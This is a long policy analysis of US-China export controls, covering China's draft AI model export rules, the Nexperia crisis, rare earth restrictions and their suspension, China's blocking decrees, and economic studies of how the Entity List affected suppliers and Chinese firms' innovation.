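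**Open release.** Moonshot publishes its model weights for anyone to download. The draft excludes AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, but National Law Review points out that weights are not yet public before their first release. Moonshot would therefore need an automatic license to publish new weights, though anyone could then copy them without one. Kimi K3's weights are already public, and ChinaTalk sees a reason for other developers to release large models quickly, before the rule is final.

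The exclusion probably covers only what a company has published. Chinese developers usually release a model's weights but keep the training code and data private, so Moonshot could still need a license to share the training code for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What "automatic" might mean

MOFCOM says an automatic license would let an export proceed practically as soon as the company reports it. Except for prohibited technologies, these licenses would cover open releases, a company's own data centers abroad, making chips at foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

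China has no procedure for automatic technology licenses yet. Colville looked at the nearest precedent, the country's automatic licenses for imported goods, which usually take ten working days. A similar wait would be a minor nuisance for most developers, but officials would see every major open release before the public could download it. Colville expects the government to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but says it could later use the same procedure to delay or block them.

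It is also unclear exactly what the draft controls cover. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models answer faster and more cheaply. DeepInfer is not a model, but Colville thinks it could count as "inference acceleration" technology for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter.

### Training data and chip designs

Two entries classify models by their training data, regardless of size or ability. The draft would prohibit exports of models that provide services and were trained on core data, defined as data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data," a broader and less sensitive category. A company that trains a model on important data could need a license to send the weights abroad, even if the data stays in China.

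Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data was lawfully public. The other applies if the data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field, and does not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also have taken security measures. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 30 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 books, so the other conditions may often be harder to meet than the percentage. A model that qualifies for either exception may still need a license under the frontier tests.

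The chip entries cover design technology for AI processors that are made with 14-nanometer or more advanced processes, or that use advanced packaging to stack chips or place them side by side. They also cover certain memory designs. MOFCOM says the controls do not apply to products made with listed technologies, so Huawei would not need a license under the catalogue to sell a finished AI processor abroad, but it could not freely send the design.

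A Chinese company that has its chips made in Taiwan must send the design to the factory. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on such overseas production. The October draft offers automatic licenses instead. The factory would still have to overcome the American presumption that many advanced chips are restricted AI processors, so the designer could get permission from Beijing within days but wait much longer for its chips.

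### The Manus sale

Manus, a Chinese start-up that develops AI agents, moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM examined the deal. According to ChinaTalk, a subsequent security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ended in the deal's reversal.

That reversal depended on the government's power to review investments. ChinaTalk argues that the draft would let officials stop a similar sale through export controls, even if the company had moved abroad. It reasons that registration already applies when a foreign party takes control of Chinese technology. This is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the text. Registration does not require approval, and the final catalogue would require a license only for listed technology, so a sale would need one only if the company's AI agents met the draft's performance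 thresholds.

The registration trigger also concerns technology in China. If a start-up had already transferred all its technology to Singapore, its later sale to an American company might not change control of any technology in China. But the transfer to Singapore would itself be an export. The draft would therefore be most useful to officials when the founders first tried to move the technology out, before a foreign buyer appeared. A minority investment that left ownership and control unchanged would not require registration on its own.

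### Security, know-how or bargaining power

MOFCOM presents the draft as a safety measure. The ministry warns that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure and government systems, and says it wants AI to remain under human control. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, and expects most AI technology to remain free to export.

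A safety rationale fits the bans on malicious code and on agents built for defense systems, but it fits the frontier tests less well. The draft would make it easier to publish a powerful model's weights openly than to license the model to one bank, even though publication also gives the weights to attackers. Kimi K3's results in the July hacking tests suggest that this risk is real. Safety also does little to explain the controls on memory design or on methods for connecting thousands of chips.

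Protecting know-how explains more of the list. The draft covers training methods, source code and chip designs that Chinese companies keep private even when they publish weights, and the registration duty covers foreign takeovers. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to keep its core technologies from flowing out. The Chinese government may see little difference between this aim and national security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

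Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), the trade policy specialist Wendy Cutler says the draft would give Beijing more control over how much it exports and to whom, and shows how fragile the truce with Washington is. The draft appeared a month after Xi visited the White House and the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and begin talks on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that when the United States restricted Chinese use of foreign data centers in November, Beijing promised "necessary measures" days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Shenzhen.

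The timing is weak evidence that the trade talks prompted the draft. MOFCOM was already consulting AI and chip companies in July, well before the September visit, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). But a rule designed to protect know-how can still become useful in negotiations. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting models flow out while making clear that it could stop them. Licensing decisions would be better evidence that Beijing uses the rule this way, for example if approvals slowed whenever trade talks went badly.

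### The Chinese draft and the American weights rule

The closest precedent is the lapsed American control on model weights, classification 4E091. The two rules share the figure of 10^26 operations but differ in most other respects.

| | American weights rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Weights | Weights, source code, architecture, and training and inference methods |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank |
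| Training data | Irrelevant | Core data leads to a ban, important data to a license |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |
| First open release | No license | Automatic license |
| Use through an interface | Not covered | Not covered for restricted models |
| The developer's own servers abroad | License, with approval or denial presumed by country | Automatic license possible |
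| Favored countries | 18 named partners | None named; easier terms for some exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Models trained abroad | Covered if the developer used advanced American chips | Covered if restricted technology leaves China |

The difference in the last row could matter for Moonshot, which the White House says trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Under the Chinese draft, weights that a company created and kept in Thailand might not count as leaving China, but source code it sent there could.

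Both governments exempt published weights, but their AI industries differ. The leading American models are closed, so BIS could control them without affecting open release. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so copying the American exemption would have left MOFCOM with little control over the country's best models. The automatic license lets MOFCOM intervene before publication.

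If MOFCOM grants those licenses as quickly as it promises, foreign users may notice no difference. But the draft would give Beijing an easy way to withhold future models. Woodward and Rogoyski saw this risk in relying on Chinese open-weight models as a backup in case Washington cut off access.

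## Nexperia and rare earths: Chinese controls on what chipmakers need

China's controls on AI models are still a draft, but its controls on more ordinary goods have already halted production abroad. On October 4, 2025, China blocked exports of cheap chips from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch company, and European carmakers ran short within weeks. Five days later it announced rules for rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electric vehicles and advanced chips. Those rules would have covered goods made in other countries. China took both steps after the United States changed a rule on company ownership.

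The two governments had already imposed export controls on each other that spring. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says China responded to President Trump's April tariffs by requiring licenses for several rare earths, then stopped exporting rare earths altogether in May after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Washington responded with is-informed letters restricting exports of chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. In June China agreed to license rare earths again, while the United States agreed to lift the new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20. CSIS thinks Washington also agreed, at least implicitly, not to impose new export controls on China. If so, Beijing had some reason to see the September ownership rule as a broken promise.

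### The 50 percent rule

BIS used to treat a subsidiary separately from its parent, so a company on the Entity List could keep buying through a firm it owned. The Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025, closed this route. BIS explains in the Federal Register that Entity List restrictions would automatically apply to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list.

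Exporters have to add up the stakes that listed companies hold in a firm. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a firm in which one listed company holds 30 percent and another 20 percent, which is enough to bring the firm under the rule. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor owns half of a repair firm in Malaysia, the listed company's indirect share of the repair firm is only 25 percent. But the distributor is itself restricted, so its 50 percent stake brings the repair firm under the rule too.

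The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so a listed company with 49 percent of the shares and every seat on the board would not trigger it. If several listed companies together own enough of a firm, the firm gets the strictest terms that apply to any of them, including the foreign direct product rule, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid 245 license applications. That small number leaves out most of the work of complying, because an exporter who knows that a customer has a listed part-owner must find out the exact share or apply for a license.

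The new rule clearly covered Nexperia, because the Chinese technology group Wingtech owned all of it. Wingtech had paid more than 30 billion yuan for the company between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing a risk of diversion to military users in China (Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025)). The restrictions did not apply to Nexperia until the new rule, which the company said gave it 60 days' grace. After that, anyone sending it American machines, software or parts would have needed a license.

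### What the Dutch government knew

The Dutch government had more than three months' warning. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes minutes of a June 12, 2025 meeting about Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech. American officials told the Dutch, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026) says the Americans presented the rule more like a ransom note than an attempt to coordinate.

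Zhang was already in conflict with his European managers. With the Dutch economics ministry's support, they had been planning since 2023 to create an independent supervisory board, bring in a Western shareholder and eventually list the company on a stock exchange. Zhang rejected the plan. Nexperia also ordered $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, though it needed only about $75 million worth. On September 25 Nexperia removed three senior finance executives at its Dutch office without explanation, according to NL Times.

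On September 30 Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law for securing vital supplies that no Dutch government had used since 1952. His order let him block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity, for up to a year, while normal production and exports continued. These powers fell short of the seizure of control that press accounts often describe. In a separate case, some of the company's directors went the next day to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

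In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Dutch economic affairs minister Karremans wrote that he had issued the order without being instructed by or consulting any other country. He told partner governments afterward. He said he acted because Zhang was moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company of his own and planned to close or shrink the European sites.

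Even if all this is true, the American rule may still have had some influence. Karremans knew what Washington wanted, and he acted on the day BIS published the rule. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) lists an exemption from the rule among the things the government had been working for "from day one." The rule may also have affected events inside the company, since the court later found signs that Zhang had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions.

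The US rule depends on ownership, so replacing Zhang would not by itself have freed Nexperia from it. Wingtech would still have owned 100 percent of the company, and Nexperia would have needed an exemption from BIS.

### The export ban and the carmakers

Within four days of the Dutch order, MOFCOM retaliated by prohibiting Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components and subassemblies. China later told the Dutch that these deliveries needed a license. The Dutch order became public only on October 12, after China had retaliated, and the minister informed parliament two days later. In a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, a member asked him why it had taken so long and whether he had correctly judged China's likely reaction beforehand.

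The ban was effective because Nexperia relies on plants in China to finish most of its chips. It makes most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to Asia, where plants cut them into chips, package them and test them. Tan puts the share that passes through China at more than 70 percent. The Dutch order had protected wafer production, but China could still stop the later steps at its plants. Plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working, but they could not replace that much capacity quickly.

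These are simple chips for airbags, lights and power systems. Carmakers cannot just buy similar ones elsewhere, because each part has to meet strict reliability standards before it goes into a car. By late October Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs reported in November that some of Nexperia's customers had stopped production, and blamed long waits for licenses and uncertainty about them. European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026, according to Tan.

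The Chinese plants also depended on the European ones for wafers, without which they had no chips to package. This gave both sides a reason to settle, but carmakers' assembly lines were likely to stop before either government felt much pressure from its own half of the supply chain.

### The rare earth rules of October 9

China's next reply, on October 9, was much broader. It required foreign companies to get MOFCOM's permission before exporting goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earth material made up more than a small share of the goods' value. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) gives the threshold as 0.1 percent. The requirement also covered goods made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). MOFCOM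 would not license exports to military users or to companies on its control lists.

Under the rules, MOFCOM would have judged applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the machines that produce them. Applications for AI research with potential military uses would have received the same review. A Taiwanese chipmaker would thus have faced the kind of review that the United States now gives H200 sales to China, and would have had to tell MOFCOM something about what it planned to produce.

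CSIS likens these rules to the American foreign direct product rule, and the part about technology is very similar, since both governments claim authority over foreign products because of how they were made. The content threshold resembles a different American rule, which covers foreign goods with American parts, but China's threshold is far stricter. The American rule usually allows up to 25 percent controlled American content in goods going to China. A $100 million machine could contain $25 million of such parts under that rule, while $100,000 of Chinese rare earths would trigger the Chinese one. China also adopted its own 50 percent ownership rule days after the American one.

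The Chinese rules would have interrupted more trade than the American rule because they required a license for every destination. A Japanese company, for example, could have needed permission to sell a motor to Canada. The Chinese rules would also have been harder to follow, because a motor manufacturer may not know which mine or refinery supplied the metal in a magnet it bought, whereas a chipmaker knows which American machines are in its factory.

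China probably could not have inspected more than a fraction of these sales. Its leverage came from its dominance in processing heavy rare earths, since it could refuse the next shipment to any company it suspected of a violation. This threat, like the American rule, loses force as buyers find other suppliers.

### What is suspended, and until when

Trump threatened China with a 100 percent tariff and a ban on critical software. He and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. The United States suspended its ownership rule, which had been in force for about six weeks, and China suspended its October rules. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and both have since moved their deadlines.

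| Control | First suspended until | Now suspended until | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 50 percent ownership rule | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 | Restrictions on companies named on the Entity List |
| Chinese rules of October 2025 on rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 | Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets, required since April 2025 |
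| Chinese ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 | Ordinary licenses, and a ban on sales to American military users |

*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) gives the American date, and *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the new date for the October rules. The ownership rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring says exporters must still investigate customers with listed part-owners during the suspension. This advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that it suspended every change the rule had made, because the rule introduced that duty.

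In 2023, China began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, which was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that suspending the ban returned both minerals to China's standard licensing system.

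Accounts differ on how much easier trade became after the Busan deal. National Law Review reported that China would issue general licenses to American users and their suppliers, in effect removing controls that dated from 2023. But the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says that general licensing requirements remain. A general license can make a control easy to comply with, but the exporter still needs permission, which the government can withdraw.

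The truce also does not protect third countries. In January 2026 China imposed new controls on exports to Japan, which processes Chinese rare earths for American customers. CSIS reports that over the first two months, China's exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent and its rare earth shipments by 78 percent.

CSIS argues that the United States damages its own export controls by bargaining with them, because allies will doubt that a rule is essential to security if Washington suspends it for a trade deal. BIS had justified the ownership rule, for example, as a way to stop restricted companies from hiding behind subsidiaries, which they can still do during the truce. The administration could answer that access to rare earths is also a security interest and that American manufacturers had no quick substitute, but it would then be conceding that China's controls worked.

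### Nexperia after the truce

On November 1, 2025, Washington and Beijing announced a deal, reached without the Dutch, under which chip shipments would resume and companies would apply to China for exemptions. In a letter to parliament on November 19, Karremans said his ministry was still verifying reports of how this would work. He suspended his order the same day, saying that China appeared to be approving exports and that the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia only had to keep informing him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

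By then the company had split. The Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following instructions from headquarters in October, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers they had received. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes severe disruption to the production chain. On February 11, 2026, the court ordered the investigation, kept Zhang suspended and left the shares with the administrator. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while its former Chinese arm has been testing wafers from local suppliers.

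The American ownership rule still affects the possible terms of a settlement. The court's measures took away Wingtech's votes, but its subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares, so the rule would apply to Nexperia again if the truce lapsed. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the court-appointed officials proposed a plan to leave it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest of the group. The rule would not cover the rest because listed companies would own less than 50 percent of it. Wingtech called the plan an expropriation. The officials deny that they want to divide the company, but say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia, partly because of export controls.

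Tan proposes a collective threat for such cases. China might not have stopped the chips if it had known that the United States and its allies would all restrict machine tools or aircraft components in reply. But a dozen or more governments would have had to accept losses over one company's dispute. The United States would also have had to defend the Dutch against retaliation that its own rule had helped provoke, when it had not even agreed to exempt Nexperia.

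### The decrees of April 2026

While the truce held, China issued rules against companies that obey foreign restrictions. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) dates Decree 834 to April 7, 2026, and Decree 835 to April 13. Both took effect immediately.

Decree 834, on supply chains, lets the Chinese government investigate foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones or discriminate against them, and then restrict the foreign companies' trade, investment and visas. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions may be enough to start an investigation. The decree also makes it riskier to collect supply chain information in China if doing so breaks other Chinese laws. That could be awkward for exporters, because the American rules on ownership and data centers require them to find out more about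 their customers.

Under Decree 835, published in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper, based on international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and the harm to China. They may then announce their finding. No person or organization may carry out such a measure or help carry it out, although Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for permission to comply within set limits. Penalties include fines, asset freezes and listing on a Malicious Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire*, which notes that the decrees leave key terms undefined.

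The decree affirms China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China, which could justify extraterritorial rules like those of October 2025.

China has begun to use these powers, though not mainly against chip controls. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that on May 2 MOFCOM issued its first blocking order against American sanctions, under older rules. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) describes findings against two European Commission investigations into Chinese companies, one in online retail and one in security equipment.

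### A company bound by both laws

Suppose a German toolmaker has agreed to sell ten machines to a Chinese company on the Entity List. American rules require a license for two of them, and BIS refuses it. The toolmaker might cancel the whole order to be safe, but no foreign law requires it to withhold the other eight. Casares-Lauritsen argues in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that Chinese claims are easiest to bring when a company withholds more than foreign law requires. The safer course is to withhold the two machines and deliver the other eight.

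A Shanghai maritime court has already ordered a Singaporean carrier to pay about 5 million yuan for returning a cargo after learning that it was headed to a manufacturer on the Entity List. No American rule appears to have required the return, and the court held that complying with a foreign measure was no defense. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in June 2026 as a model for other courts. The ruling also rested on the carrier's unfair contract terms, so it is weaker authority than its publicity suggests.

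It does not settle what would happen with the two machines. A pending case may do so, because it concerns American banks that froze about $40 million as US sanctions law required. American agencies' penalty guidelines do not list foreign compulsion as a defense. A company facing a direct conflict can ask one government for a license or the other for an exemption, but neither has to grant it.

Nexperia's managers are in this position because of Dutch measures rather than American ones. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, alleging that they had carried out discriminatory Dutch restrictions. In August the court froze Nexperia's holdings in Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands in November and, according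 to Wingtech, is seeking $2 billion.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. It says most of its obligations under the ruling carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation.

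## Measured effects on supply chains and research

ASML's revenue warnings, Nvidia's write-offs and Wingtech's damages claims all come from companies with an interest in the numbers they report. Economists have tried to measure the effects independently, usually by comparing firms that lost a customer or supplier to US export restrictions with similar firms that did not. Most of their work concerns the Entity List, which BIS has used since 1997 and which restricts only some companies. The chip rules of October 2022 are much harder to study because they apply to all of China and leave few unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

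### What American suppliers lost

The most detailed study of suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer, over the three years before and after each listing.

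Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group, while their investment did not fall significantly. They did not replace the customers they had lost. Over the next three years, they did not gain a significant number of customers in the United States, and the shares of their customers based in Europe and allied Asian countries did not rise.

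Suppliers also left Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than the comparison firms did, and they started fewer new ones in China. The paper's coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply that new relationships fell by 38 to 41 percent. Its text reports a fall of 60 to 68 percent, which looks like an arithmetic error.

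The study's largest figure is a $130 billion loss in suppliers' market value. In the 20 trading days after a listing, suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than a standard market model predicted, an average loss of $857 million per supplier. The researchers multiplied that average by 156 suppliers. Because share prices reflect expected earnings, the $130 billion measures the profits investors expected suppliers to lose, not lost sales.

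The study covers every industry, and its share price and accounting data end in 2022, so it gives little information about the chip rules. Its main estimates exclude 17 cases in which a later listing hurt the supplier's share price more than the first did. This may exaggerate the average loss, although the researchers got similar, but less precise, results when they included those cases.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* combines the New York Fed's findings with comments from industry experts and adds no measurement of its own. Another CSIS study, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation at thirty firms after the chip controls. The sample is small, and booming demand for AI chips could have hidden a loss.

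These results are still better evidence than the forecasts that preceded the controls. ITIF (2019) estimated that American companies could lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years if the government drew up too broad a list of emerging technologies. The estimate was for a hypothetical list and came three years before the chip rules.

### What happened to listed Chinese firms

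Listed Chinese firms appear to have lost far more than their American suppliers. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa 2026), a study from the American research organization MITRE, compared listed firms with unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries. After a listing, revenue fell by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Solvency did not change significantly, so the firms generally did not look more likely to fail.

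Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough financial data for the study. Those in the sample averaged 637 employees before they were listed, so the result may not apply to a much larger firm like Huawei.

China as a whole probably lost less than the 58 percent suggests. A listed firm can move its business to a new, unlisted company, and the move would appear in the data as a loss. Customers may also switch to an unlisted Chinese rival. If that rival is in the comparison group, its growth widens the gap between the groups even though the sales have stayed in China.

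Crosignani and colleagues found evidence that listed Chinese firms replaced lost suppliers with Chinese ones. The listed firms formed 49 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparison firms did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. But a count of suppliers does not measure the quality or price of what they sell. If the MITRE estimate is roughly right, the replacements were often not good enough to preserve the listed firms' sales.

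### Did losing American goods spur innovation?

Four studies of Chinese firms have conflicting results. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a large increase in research and patenting after a 2007 American rule restricted goods with military uses. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also report increases. The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found a decline in patents.

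| Study | Firms studied | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods restricted in 2007 | Importers of goods that BIS dropped from the draft rule | R&D spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% | Predates the chip controls by 15 years |
| Cao and colleagues | Patenting firms on the Entity List | Unlisted firms with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality | Covers listings only through 2019 |
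| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Companies not on the Entity List, or not yet | Patent applications and R&D up | Leaves out privately held firms |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on China's stock exchanges | Manufacturers not under the controls | R&D intensity up 16.58% in the next year | Part of the increase came through subsidies |

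The 2007 study has the most convincing comparison group. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had bought goods in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had bought only goods in the dropped ones. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly, and their related patent applications more than quadrupled.

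The two groups still differed from the start, because BIS chose which items to drop based on their military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them. The result also may not apply to today's controls, because a company that can develop a substitute for an American machine part may not be able to do the same for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

The studies may conflict partly because of what they measure. R&D intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises when revenue falls, even if research spending stays the same. After a 58 percent fall in revenue, a constant research budget would be 2.4 times as large a share as before. A firm can also make fewer discoveries despite spending more on research, especially if it has lost its former collaborators.

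Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while those without such partners tended to patent more after a listing. A sample with few American partnerships could therefore show an increase in patents even if the Entity List harmed the most connected firms.

Chinese export controls seem to have had a similar effect in other countries. Albertson and colleagues cite research that found that after China cut rare earth exports in 2010, innovation and exports rose outside China in industries that depend on the metals.

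### Why the causes are hard to separate

A Chinese chipmaker's accounts alone cannot show whether American export controls caused its subsidized research. Suppose the United States adds the company to the Entity List, and the next year the company receives a subsidy of 1 billion yuan from the Chinese government and spends it on research. If the government paid because of the listing, the research is an effect of American policy. If the government had already planned the payment under Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan, the research would have happened anyway.

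Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones isolates the effect of the controls only if both groups would otherwise have received similar subsidies. They probably would not have, because Washington tends to list companies in industries that Beijing already favors. Removing all subsidies from the estimate would create the opposite error, since some of them are China's response to the controls.

Stockpiling also distorts the timing of measured effects. A company that expects a restriction may buy three years' worth of equipment, so its imports rise before the rule and its output stays steady afterward. If a study's data begin on the day of the rule, output sustained by the stockpile could look like successful substitution.

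### Chinese chips, memory and tools

China now makes AI chips with specifications close to those of some Nvidia chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C in computing performance and memory. But these comparisons use theoretical maximum speeds and leave out software and reliability. The high prices Chinese buyers pay for H200 servers suggest that software and reliability matter.

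Quantity is a bigger problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, and a forecast that the share would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei could increase its output over those years and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's is growing too.

Memory may limit the output of AI processors as much as manufacturing the processors does. When Del Sozzo and colleagues wrote, Chinese companies were making HBM2, an eight-year-old standard for high-bandwidth memory, and had announced plans to ship the next major generation, HBM3, in 2026. Those announcements do not establish how many usable units a factory will produce. Chipmaking tools are a third constraint, since China still makes very few lithography machines.

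The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its large LongCat-2.0 model entirely on domestic computing power. If so, Chinese chips can now replace American ones for training a model of that size, although this one example does not show how much longer the training took or what it cost.

### Chip gaps and model lags

Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States and the best it could export to China. The B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Allowing H200 exports to China returned the gap to what it would have been under the original October 2022 rule. In computing power per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

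These ratios describe what American rules allow, but few H200s have reached Chinese buyers. The calculation assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside American control sells a comparable chip. It leaves out memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength.

The gap will widen again if the H200 remains the limit. The same researchers found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If TPP grows at that rate, a 3.54-fold gap would exceed sevenfold in about a year and a half.

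The gap in chips can be large while the gap in models is smaller. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 by making better use of limited hardware. But the H800 had the same TPP as the H100 and differed mainly in its slower links to other chips. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore only partly evidence that clever engineering can overcome a strict rule, because it also suggests that the first rule was too loose.

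By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

Neither figure measures what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. Raschka also put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, although Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford. So a developer can lag for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as its budget or the quality of its research.

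Chinese developers have also obtained computing power from rented data centers abroad and smuggled chips, and some may have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Their lag behind American developers reflects these practices as well as the written rules. Perfect enforcement might have lengthened the lag, or better training methods might have made up the difference.

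A single leading model is also a poor measure of a country's computing power. A company can concentrate its chips on one training run and then have too few to serve millions of customers or test many research ideas at once. If the controls work mainly by limiting service and research, their effect would appear in prices, waiting times and the number of experiments long before it appeared in benchmarks. A three-month lag is also a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly.

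### The exemption for published research

Most published research falls outside American export controls, which do not cover technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The regulations define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan can therefore help develop a new training method and publish it with colleagues in Beijing without a license.

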